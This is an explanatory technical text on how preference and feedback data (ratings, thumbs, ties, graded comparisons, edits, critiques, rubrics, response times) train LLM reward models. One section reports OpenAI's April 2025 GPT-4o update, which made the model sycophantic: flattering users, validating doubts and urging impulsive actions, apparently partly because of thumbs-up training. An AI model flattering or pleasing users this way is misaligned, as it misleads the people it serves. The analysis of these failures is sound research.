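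The Persona result needs a different explanation. If all 12 profiles had judged the same pairs equally often, the method could have identified the right profile from a single comparison at most 17% of the time, because a comparison has only two possible outcomes. The 57% accuracy therefore suggests that the prompts or answers differed between profiles and gave the method extra clues.

A developer using MoPLEx also has to choose the number of groups in advance. The UltraFeedback test used only prompts where the four criteria produced different rankings, so the groups were easier to separate than they would be among labelers who mostly agree.

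## What changes when people rate answers or grade their preferences?

Ratings show how good an answer is, and graded comparisons show how much better it is than another. Rankings don't record either directly. This extra information is reliable only if labelers use the scale the same way, but one person's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3. When NVIDIA tested both formats on the same answers, reward models trained on either one were about equally accurate, and a model trained on both was slightly more accurate.

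### Numerical ratings

In a rating task, a labeler sees a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a number, such as 1 to 5. The simplest feedback model treats this rating, q, as a sum of three parts:

$$q=r+b+\varepsilon$$

Here r is the answer's reward, b is the labeler's personal offset (positive for a lenient labeler and negative for a strict one), and ε is random noise that averages zero. If the noise follows a normal distribution and all labelers have the same offset, maximizing the likelihood means minimizing the squared difference between the rating and the reward model's score. If a labeler rates an answer 4 and the reward model scores it 3.2, the loss is 0.64.

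Squared error treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, even if labelers save the 5 for nearly perfect answers. An ordered-category model instead estimates a threshold between each rating and the next. The labeler forms a noisy impression of the answer and reports the category it falls into. If c_j is the threshold between ratings j and j + 1, then

$$P(q\le j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c_j-r)}}$$

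Subtracting neighbouring cumulative probabilities gives the probability of each rating, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the rating the labeler gave. With thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3, an answer with a reward of 2 gets a 5 from 27% of labelers, a 4 from 46% and a 3 from 22%. If labelers rarely give a 5, the estimated top threshold rises, so the rewards don't have to fall.

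Both models have trouble with differences between labelers. Suppose a strict labeler rates two answers 2 and 3, and a lenient one rates them 4 and 5. The gap is 1 in both cases, because each labeler's offset cancels when we subtract one rating from the other. Policy training needs only the gaps between answers to the same prompt, so offsets do no harm if one person rates all the answers to a prompt and the developer trains on the differences.

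Offsets do not cancel when different people rate answers to different prompts. If the noise and the offsets both have a standard deviation of 1 point, and two labelers each rate four answers to a different prompt, the difference between their average ratings has a standard error of 1.58 points. Rating more answers can't bring it below 1.41, because each labeler's offset affects all of their ratings. Developers can reduce this error by having several people rate the answers to each prompt, or by giving each labeler a random mix of prompts and estimating how lenient that person is. Subtraction also can't correct for a labeler who uses only the middle of the scale, because this shrinks the gaps between their ratings.

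### When do ratings tell more than a ranking?

A labeler could either rate K answers or rank them. We can use Fisher information, which measures how precisely replies reveal the rewards, to work out which format gives better estimates of the gaps between answers. Suppose the answers are about equally good, rankings follow Plackett-Luce, and ratings have normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, measured in Plackett-Luce reward units. One set of ratings estimates the gap between two answers with a variance of 2s². The corresponding figure for a ranking is 2(K − 1)/(K − H_K), where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. The two are equal when

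$$s=\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{K-H_K}}$$

| Answers | Ratings are more informative if their noise is below |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 1.14 |

These break-even points are calculated from two simplified models, not measured from labeling data. They can be compared with 1.28, the standard deviation of the Gumbel errors behind Plackett-Luce rankings. For four answers, ratings and rankings are almost equally informative if both are equally noisy. For nine, the ranking is clearly more informative unless people rate more consistently than they rank.

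To apply this to a real scale, a developer has to convert rating points into reward units. Suppose a labeler's ratings vary by about one point. Four ratings are then more informative than a ranking of four answers if an answer that is one point better wins less than 78% of direct comparisons. One point is realistic for a seven-point scale. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that one person's rating differed by 1.08 points on average from the rounded average of three others. Some of that difference comes from personal offsets, which cancel within a prompt.

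### Thumbs up or down

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a rating with two categories. The person decides whether an answer is good enough, and the usual model is

$$P(\text{up})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-c)}}$$

where c is the person's standard. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for a thumbs-up, and of one minus this probability for a thumbs-down.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down gives almost as much information as a five-point rating for borderline answers, but much less for very good ones. If the standard is 0 and an answer's reward is also 0, a thumb rating gives 85% as much information as a five-point rating with the thresholds above. If the reward is 3, it gives only 17% as much, because nearly everyone gives a thumbs-up whether the answer is good or excellent. For two answers close to the standard, a direct comparison gives twice as much information about the gap between their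 rewards as a thumb rating on each, provided both kinds of feedback are equally noisy. But people can give a thumb rating while using a product, without having to read a second answer.

Not everyone who reads an answer clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied, but only 2% of them click, compared with 6% of dissatisfied users. Then only a third of the clicks will be thumbs-up. If these click rates are the same for every answer, they lower the log-odds of a thumbs-up by the same amount for each answer, so comparisons between answers stay correct. But answers that change who clicks can bias these comparisons, for example if flattery prompts satisfied users to click more often.

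### Why DPO needs more than one answer

DPO's β log Z(x) term cancels when a labeler compares or ranks answers to the same prompt. When a person judges one answer, it remains alongside the implicit reward, s:

$$P(\text{up})=\sigma\big(s+\beta\log Z(x)-c\big)$$

In the earlier example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the middle answer had an implicit reward of −0.03 and β log Z(x) was 1.03. If the standard is 0.5, 62% of people should give this answer a thumbs-up. Without the β log Z(x) term, the prediction falls to 37%.

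Leaving out Z(x) also causes a problem in training. If people would give a thumbs-up to every likely answer to a prompt, a loss that ignored Z(x) would push the policy to make all of these answers more likely than the starting model did. This is impossible because the probabilities must add up to 1.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replace the missing term with a reference point. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, takes its name from the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. For a desirable answer, the loss is

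$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(s-\beta z_0)\big],\qquad z_0=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

For an undesirable answer, the difference inside σ changes sign and λ_U replaces λ_D. Developers can use the two weights to correct for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable answers. If there is one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting λ_U to 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15.

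We can see why a reference point helps by averaging the DPO formula over the policy's own answers. For the best policy, the average reward is βz₀ + β log Z(x). Subtracting this from the reward of one answer gives

$$r-\bar r=s-\beta z_0$$

and Z(x) cancels. In the example, the average reward is 1.35, so the three answers score 0.65, −0.35 and −1.35. KTO therefore asks whether an answer is better than the policy's usual answer to the same prompt, instead of whether it meets a fixed standard. This is a different feedback model, and it suits a user who gives a thumbs-down to any disappointing answer better than one who checks answers against written rules.

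In practice, the cancellation is only approximate. Measuring z₀ properly would require sampling from the policy, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with an answer to another prompt, averages the log-probability ratios, and sets the average to zero if it is negative. All examples in the batch share this estimate, although each prompt has its own Z(x).

### How well KTO works

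KTO's loss also has a different shape from DPO's. If a desirable answer scores 3 below the reference point, KTO pushes its score up about a twentieth as hard as a logarithmic loss would. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this weaker push protects training from wrong labels, but warn that KTO may also ignore examples that are correct but hard to learn. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* derives a version of KTO for a yes-or-no classifier and describes it as a variant of logistic regression.

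 This 2025 paper notes that the variant gives less weight to examples the classifier already predicts confidently.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO mostly on existing comparisons. They split each pair, labeling the preferred answer desirable and the other undesirable. The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback.

| Training method | Problems solved |
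|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0% |
| DPO | 40.0% |
| KTO | 53.5% |
| KTO, one answer from each pair | 50.0% |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5% |
| KTO with a logarithmic loss | 42.5% |

KTO's solve rate was 13.5 percentage points higher than DPO's, but most of this advantage disappeared when KTO used a logarithmic loss like DPO's. The gain seems to come mainly from the shape of the loss, so it doesn't show that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give developers more information than comparisons do. Removing the reference point lowered KTO's score by 4 points.

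Other tests show that KTO doesn't need pairs. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters trained with KTO still did better than its DPO counterpart after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable answers. They also used KTO to train Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant data with only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data. This model's answers beat the dataset's reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for a model trained with DPO on all the pairs. The margins of error were nearly 4 points, so the two methods were about equal.

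These labels still came from people or AI judges who had compared answers. Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from users with different standards, and the experiments do not test how well KTO handles those differences. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when feedback is already binary, and expect DPO to do better on comparisons with little noise and few contradictions. Researchers have since extended the approach to other kinds of model, as in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025).

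### Thumbs data in the GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considered this signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company thought the signal had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

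Besides using thumbs data, the update changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not report how much of the problem came from the thumbs data.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem either. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs and side-by-side preferences, so answers that please users in the moment can score well in both training and testing. Replacing thumbs with rankings might not have helped, because the same users might also have ranked the flattering answer first. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term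 feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Ties

A comparison with a tie option asks which answer is better, or whether they are about equal. The Rao-Kupper model extends Bradley-Terry to this case:

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+\lambda e^{r_2}},\qquad \lambda\ge 1$$

Swapping the two rewards in the formula gives the probability that the second answer wins, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. When λ is 1, ties have zero probability and the formula is Bradley-Terry. When λ is 2, equally good answers tie a third of the time, and answers with a reward gap of 2 tie 15% of the time. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the outcome the labeler chose. DPO can use this model too, because the probabilities depend only on the reward gap.

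Developers have either dropped ties or counted each one as half a preference in each direction. The table shows the gap a Bradley-Terry model would estimate with each method from unlimited replies by labelers who follow the Rao-Kupper model with λ = 2.

| True gap | Ties dropped | Ties counted as half each way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.52 | 1.83 |

Dropping ties exaggerates the gaps between answers by about a quarter to a third, and counting each tie as half a win for each answer shrinks the gaps by about a tenth, but neither changes which answer comes out ahead.

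In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue against using the Rao-Kupper model because it adds a number, λ, that developers have to tune, and because a reward model doesn't need to predict ties. The first objection is not very strong, since maximum likelihood can estimate λ along with the rewards. A more serious weakness is that the Rao-Kupper model treats every tie as evidence that the answers are close in quality, but labelers may also mark a tie because they can't tell which answer is better or want to finish quickly.

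Liu and colleagues instead count ties as half a preference each way. They trained two small models, a Gemma and a Llama, on 32,768 comparisons and varied the share of ties. On RewardBench, a test set from outside the training data, replacing a quarter of the untied pairs with ties raised the Gemma model's accuracy from 83.2% to 84.9% and barely changed the Llama model's. With half the pairs tied, both models did slightly worse than with no ties. Training only on ties failed because a reward model can fit them perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

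### Graded comparisons

In a graded comparison, the labeler says which answer is better and also whether it is slightly better, better or much better. We can model this with thresholds, as for ratings, but the thresholds now apply to the gap d between the two rewards:

$$P(\text{grade }j\text{ or higher})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-t_j)}}$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "slightly better", 1 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If the first answer's reward is 2 higher than the second's, labelers call the first answer much better 27% of the time, better 46% of the time and slightly better 15% of the time, and they prefer the second answer the other 12% of the time. The exact loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the chosen grade.

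Researchers often use simpler losses that adjust the Bradley-Terry loss according to the grade. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compares two of these, in which m is 1, 2 or 3 for the three grades. The table also includes Liu and colleagues' loss, in which z is the share of a preference that goes to the better answer. The last two columns assume a predicted gap of 1 and use z = 0.75 for "slightly better" and z = 1 for "much better".

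| Loss | Formula | Slightly better | Much better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | −log σ(d) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| Scaled | −m log σ(d) | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Soft label | −z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d) | 0.56 | 0.31 |

The margin loss requires a wider gap for a stronger preference. The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating a strong preference two or three times in the data. The soft-label loss for "slightly better" is lowest when the gap is 1.10, so it moves both wider and narrower gaps toward that value.

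For the soft-label loss to recover the right rewards, labelers' average reply has to equal the share of people who prefer the first answer. Liu and colleagues suggest telling labelers that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer, which differs from the phrase's everyday meaning. If almost everyone slightly prefers the answer with one fewer typo, labelers following these instructions would give it the strongest grade, and the grade wouldn't show how little the typo matters.

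Liu and colleagues tested their loss with labels simulated by a large reward model. These labels satisfied the assumption about averages by design. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five training runs.

| Possible replies | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| With a tie option | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| With ties and "slightly" grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
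| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a third reply produced most of the gain, and five replies did little better than three. On new examples from the original dataset, the gains were under 1 percentage point. The test shows what graded replies could add if people used the grades exactly as intended.

People may not use grades in the same way. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 graded comparisons through two labeling companies. Scale AI's labelers most often chose grades near "better" for one answer or the other, while the combined grades from Translated's labelers clustered around zero. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its labelers to give stronger judgments, but Translated's labelers also worked on different prompts, in languages other than English, where the answers may have been closer in quality. A developer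 who pools such data with the scaled loss may give one company's labelers more influence for reasons unrelated to the answers. Giving both groups the same pairs would show how far their thresholds differ.

### Do ratings and comparisons agree?

In the 2023 study by Bansal and colleagues, 13 people rated answers from 1 to 7 and 13 others compared the same answers in 500 pairs, with "equal" as an option. The ratings and comparisons gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs. (The paper's text gives 58% for people, but its tables show that this was the figure for GPT-3.5.)

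Most disagreements between the ratings and the comparisons involved a tie. In 45% of pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The two formats gave opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs.

Much of the disagreement might also have occurred even if everyone had used the same format. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between people who compared answers, they gave half credit if only one side called a pair equal. By this measure, one person agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. The same rule gives 63% agreement between ratings and comparisons. The two figures are not fully comparable, because four people judged each item and pooling their judgments should raise agreement. But they suggest that differences between people explain a large part of the 59.4% disagreement.

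The evaluation format also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the ratings-trained system improved the win rate by 5.3 percentage points and the comparison-trained system by 11.2. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings-trained system gained 5.0 points and the comparison-trained system 4.3. A developer who evaluates a model only with the format used in training may therefore overestimate that format's advantage.

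NVIDIA's labelers were much more consistent in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The same people rated two answers on five-point scales and then graded their preference, which had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. The correlation is high partly because people can keep their own replies consistent and because the researchers averaged the three most similar judgments and removed disputed pairs. Even so, labelers consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Comparisons can therefore reveal differences too small to show up on a five-point scale.

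### Which format trains a better reward model?

HelpSteer2 has both ratings and graded comparisons for the same answers, which makes it an unusually fair test of the two types of feedback. Wang and colleagues trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on each type and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training data | Loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of five qualities | Squared error | 92.4 |
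| Helpfulness ratings | Squared error | 93.0 |
| Comparisons | Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Comparisons | Margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons | Scaled | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons | Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons | Scaled | 93.7 |

Ratings and graded comparisons did about equally well. The scaled loss scored 1.2 points higher than ordinary Bradley-Terry training, and using both types of feedback added another point. These differences are small, since sampling error is roughly half a point per score. RewardBench has also become less useful for separating strong models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* stopped using it because the best models exceeded 95% and some test pairs contained clues unrelated to quality.

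The grades made even less difference when the researchers trained policies directly with DPO. On Arena-Hard, the ordinary, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with margins of error of nearly 3 points.

A developer who has only ratings can convert them into comparisons by treating the higher-rated answer as preferred, but Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that Bradley-Terry models trained this way were comparatively weak. Ratings are more useful when a developer needs an absolute standard. The ratings-trained model's scores usually fell between 0 and 4, where 3 meant "mostly helpful", so a developer could use it to discard every answer that scored below 3. The best comparison-trained model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which a developer could use only to compare answers to the same prompt.

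## What can edits, written comments and behaviour add?

Edits and written comments show what is wrong with an answer, which a ranking doesn't record, and users' behaviour gives developers feedback without extra work from labelers. To learn from any of these, a developer has to make an assumption about why the person acted. A doctor may edit a model's draft because the model made a mistake, or because the doctor knows something that wasn't in the model's input. In a small test with human labelers, training on marked passages beat training on pairwise choices. But none of the experiments below compares mixed feedback with K-way rankings for the same amount of labeler time.

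### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many kinds of feedback with one formula. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, in which people choose an option more often if it implies a higher reward. A developer first specifies the set of options, C, and then a grounding, ψ, which translates each option into the behaviour or answer it implies. The probability that the person chooses option c is

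$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\eta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\eta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

If an option fits several answers, their average reward replaces r. η measures how consistently the person picks the best option. When η is 0, they choose at random, and when it is very large, they almost always choose the best option.

For a pairwise comparison, the options are the two answers, and η = 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, each made from the answers that remain. We could also treat a ranking as a single choice among all possible orders, but then we have to define the reward of an order. Suppose it is three times the reward of the first answer, plus twice that of the second, plus that of the third. If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the orders B, A, C and A, C, B are then equally likely, whereas Plackett-Luce gives them probabilities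 of 0.216 and 0.179. The formula can therefore produce a different feedback model for each set of options.

When a person writes a demonstration, they choose from all the answers they could have written. We can't compute the denominator of the choice probability, because it sums over all those answers, but a language model already assigns each answer a probability. If we use the policy's probability π(y|x) in place of the whole fraction, the negative log-likelihood of a written answer y is −log π(y|x), which is the supervised fine-tuning loss.

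Corrections come from robotics, where a person might push a robot's arm while it moves. The options are all the pushes the person could make, and the grounding is the path the robot would follow after each one. For text, the options would be all the edits a person could make. In a simpler version, the only options are the original answer and the edited one, so an edit becomes a pairwise comparison.

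This decision affects what a developer learns from an edit. Suppose a user corrects the date in an email but leaves a clumsy opening. If the options include every possible edit, leaving the opening alone is evidence that the user likes it. If the only options are the original email and the edited one, both have the same opening, so the edit provides no evidence about it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a developer can't see the options people had in mind and may get them wrong.

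### Edits

People who use a model to draft emails or code often edit the result for their own purposes. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows that each edit can provide three training signals. The model can be trained to imitate the edited text, to prefer the edited text to the draft using DPO, or to minimize the number of changes users make.

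Training a model to imitate the edited text assumes that this text is close to the best possible answer, while DPO assumes only that it is better than the draft. Scoring drafts by the number of changes assumes that drafts with more changes are worse, but one wrong digit in a dose can matter more than a clumsy paragraph that takes many changes to fix.

To justify DPO, Misra and colleagues make an assumption about how often users turn a text y into another text y′:

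$$\frac{q(y'\mid y)}{q(y\mid y')}=\frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi^*(y)}$$

Here q is the probability of the edit and π* is the best policy. If the best policy gives y′ four times as often as y, users who see y change it to y′ four times as often as users who see y′ change it to y. The two texts can form a pair in either direction, depending on which one the starting model wrote. Multiplying the probability of each draft by the probability of the edit, the starting model's probabilities cancel, leaving

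$$P(y'\text{ is the edited version})=\sigma\!\left(\frac{c(y)-c(y')}{\beta}\right)$$

where c is the average amount of editing a text needs and β is the weight of the drift penalty. This is the Bradley-Terry model, with less editing meaning a higher reward. The assumption is hard to check because real edit logs rarely contain the same two texts in both directions.

Misra and colleagues tested the approach with simulated users. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote summaries and emails, and Qwen3-32B edited them to match hidden style preferences. "Strong" users edited for every preference and "weak" users for only some. The table shows how many changes per token a strong user made to each trained model's new drafts.

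| Training method | Summaries, strong users' edits | Summaries, weak users' edits | Emails, strong users' edits | Emails, weak users' edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among trained policies | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Training on the sum of the imitation and DPO losses worked much better than training on either one alone for summaries, but no better than DPO alone for emails. The last method tries several trained policies on new users and increasingly uses those whose outputs need the least editing. At its worst, it trailed the best method by about as much as the summed loss did at its worst. The researchers did not test training on the number of changes.

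These simulated users edited only to satisfy preferences the model could learn, but real users often add information the model never had. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed 30,000 patient visits for which an AI product had drafted clinical notes. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited contained at least one change the model's input didn't support. For example, a doctor might add a recent test result, and training a model to reproduce that edit teaches it to invent test results.

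Jeong and colleagues tested training models on edits, using hospital discharge summaries. Real edits were not publicly available, so GPT-5.5 edited model-written drafts to match clinicians' summaries. Three small models trained on these edits produced summaries that were closer to the clinicians' but contained more unsupported claims. One Qwen model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

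The researchers then had GPT-5.5 identify unsupported edits and reversed them before training. This kept much of the improvement and mostly prevented the fall in accuracy. Nurse practitioners checked summaries for 10 hospital stays and found that in eight, the untrained model's summaries were better supported than those of the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the untrained model in nine. The filter also makes mistakes, and for one of the three models it agreed with clinicians on 78% of edits.

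### Marked passages

Marking a passage takes less work than rewriting it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to mark passages they liked or disliked and tick their reasons. The model that wrote the answer then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each new version and the one before it formed a preference pair.

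This assumes that every rewrite improves the answer, but CH-Wang and colleagues note that an intermediate version could be worse if its style or aims no longer fit together.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different kinds of pairs. Four people then judged 263 comparisons of the trained models' answers to 40 new prompts.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo score from human judges |
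|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1383 |
| Labelers' choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and first rewrite | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and final version | 277 | 1612 |
| Each version and the next | 1,303 | 1634 |

The last method rated 169 points above ordinary choices, which on the usual Elo scale means it should win about 73% of comparisons against them (95% confidence interval 51% to 81%).

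Unlike the model trained on ordinary choices, the models trained on rewrites also received supervised fine-tuning on the final versions. That fine-tuning probably doesn't explain the gain by itself, since a model that received only fine-tuning scored 1377. A bigger problem is that no model was trained on rewrites made without human marks, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from people's feedback and how much from asking the model to revise its answers.

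### Written comments

Free text is the hardest feedback to fit into a probability model. Jeon and colleagues treat an instruction as a choice among possible instructions, each of which fits a set of behaviours. "Avoid the rug" fits every path that doesn't cross the rug. To model a comment such as "this sounds cold" in this way, a developer would need to know what else the person might have written and which answers would have satisfied them. A language model can estimate how likely a comment is, but that estimate doesn't show how the comment's probability depends on the answer's reward.

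Researchers therefore usually turn comments into edits, scores or pairs. *HelpSteer3* (2025) used more than 7,000 annotators. One group commented on answers, and separate groups edited the answers based on those comments. The researchers trained one model to write comments and another to make edits, and used the two together to improve new answers. This keeps the comments as text, but the models learn to imitate people's comments and edits instead of estimating a reward from them.

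Comments can also help train AI judges that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. A judge that guesses is right half the time, so training that rewards only the correct choice often rewards bad critiques. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also reward the judge for writing a critique similar to a person's. A second model learns to predict this reward for data without human critiques. They report that their judges consistently beat the best judges rewarded only for correct choices.

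Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, argue that a single similarity score throws away too much detail. They turn each human critique into a list of key points, then check whether the judge's critique covers each one correctly, omits it or gets it wrong. If it covers m points, omits u and gets e wrong, its score is

$$\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

The judge receives this score as a bonus only when it chooses the correct answer. If all its attempts choose the wrong answer, it sees which points it missed, but not the correct choice, and tries again. Li and colleagues trained judges on 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 without. These judges consistently outperformed earlier methods, including the similarity-based one, across seven test sets.

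Different critiques can still get the same score. A critique that covers four points and omits two scores 0.8, and so does one that covers four and gets one wrong. The list of key points preserves this distinction, so showing it to the judge can help.

Turning a comment into a preference pair loses even more information. If a user writes, "Use metric units from now on," a pair can show that a metric version of this answer is better, but not that the user wants metric units in future answers. If an edited answer is both shorter and more accurate, the pair doesn't show which change the user wanted. *Text2Grad* (2025) keeps some of this information by linking each criticism to a passage. Human evaluators agreed with its reward model's annotations on 94% of code examples and 86% of examples in a general text dataset.

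### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for answers to one prompt. People can write the criteria and decide how much each one matters, and an AI judge then checks every answer against them. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns these checks into a reward by adding up the weights of the criteria an answer meets and dividing by the total weight:

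$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here z_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives a weight of 5 to the correct dose, 3 to listing side effects and 2 to plain language. An answer that gives the correct dose in plain language but lists no side effects scores 0.7. An answer with the wrong dose that meets the other two criteria scores 0.5. The scores show that the first answer is better, but a ranking alone wouldn't show which criteria either answer met.

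This approach assumes that the rubric covers everything important, that the weights are right and that the judge applies the criteria correctly. In the example, an answer with a dangerous dose still gets half the marks when the weights are added up. To prevent this, the developer would need to give no reward unless the dose is correct.

Rubrics need to fit the prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), language models used reference answers to write rubrics for medical and science questions. Training on these rubrics improved results substantially, while one fixed list of general criteria did worse because it left out what each question required.

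A good rubric can still miss faults that appear only as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) finds new criteria by comparing pairs of answers during training. This improved results on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions) by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone.

Developers can also use ordinary preferences to train a model to write rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains a rubric writer and a judge together, rewarding them when the judge picks the answer people preferred. But a rubric can lead the judge to that answer for the wrong reason. If the preferred answers are usually longer, a criterion that favours length could earn a high reward, and only people's own reasons would reveal the mistake.

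### Reply times

A labeler who picks an answer quickly probably has a stronger preference than one who hesitates. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) cites psychological research that supports this. In a common model of decision-making, the labeler gathers noisy evidence until it favours one answer strongly enough. When rewards are scaled suitably, the model's choices follow Bradley-Terry, and the average decision time falls as the reward gap grows.

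| Reward gap | Chance of picking the better answer | Average time, relative to an even choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Response times are most useful when the gap between two answers is large, because choices alone then reveal little about its size. As the gap grows from 4 to 6, the chance that a person picks the better answer rises by less than 2 percentage points, but the average response time falls by almost a third.

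*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) estimates preferences from the average choice divided by the average response time. If we count a choice of the first answer as +1 and of the second as −1, this ratio is 1 for a gap of 2 in the table and 2 for a gap of 4. It grows in proportion to the gap, while the average choice levels off. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a loss designed so that small errors in estimating the times do not bias the rewards. In tests on preferences between images, it significantly outperformed methods that used only the choices.

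Long answers take more time to read than images take to view. If an even choice takes 20 seconds of thought, a gap of 2 takes about 15 seconds and a gap of 4 about 10. Reading time could easily vary by more than these 5-second differences. A developer would have to separate reading time from deciding time, and remove choices during which the labeler took a break. A quick decision, like near-unanimous agreement, may also mean only that the difference is easy to see.

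### What users do next

Users also react to answers in their next message, by complaining, asking for clarification or moving on. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for such reactions in WildChat and LMSYS, two collections of conversations with chatbots. It tested whether a model could learn from what users said as well as from whether the reaction was positive or negative. Learning from both improved results on the short questions in MT-Bench but not on the longer, more complex ones in WildBench.

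A developer who trains a model on users' follow-up messages has to distinguish reactions to the answer from changes of subject. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that uses the follow-up message to calculate how much to raise or lower the answer's probability. When the follow-up was unrelated to the answer, the change was close to zero. This avoids learning from irrelevant messages, but it may also ignore users who moved on because they were satisfied.

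Behaviour is harder to interpret because users don't explain it. Suppose half of all answers satisfy users, and users leave after 60% of satisfactory answers and 40% of unsatisfactory ones. Then only 60% of the users who leave are satisfied, so leaving is weak evidence of a good answer. Copying is probably stronger evidence, although some people copy an answer to correct it elsewhere.

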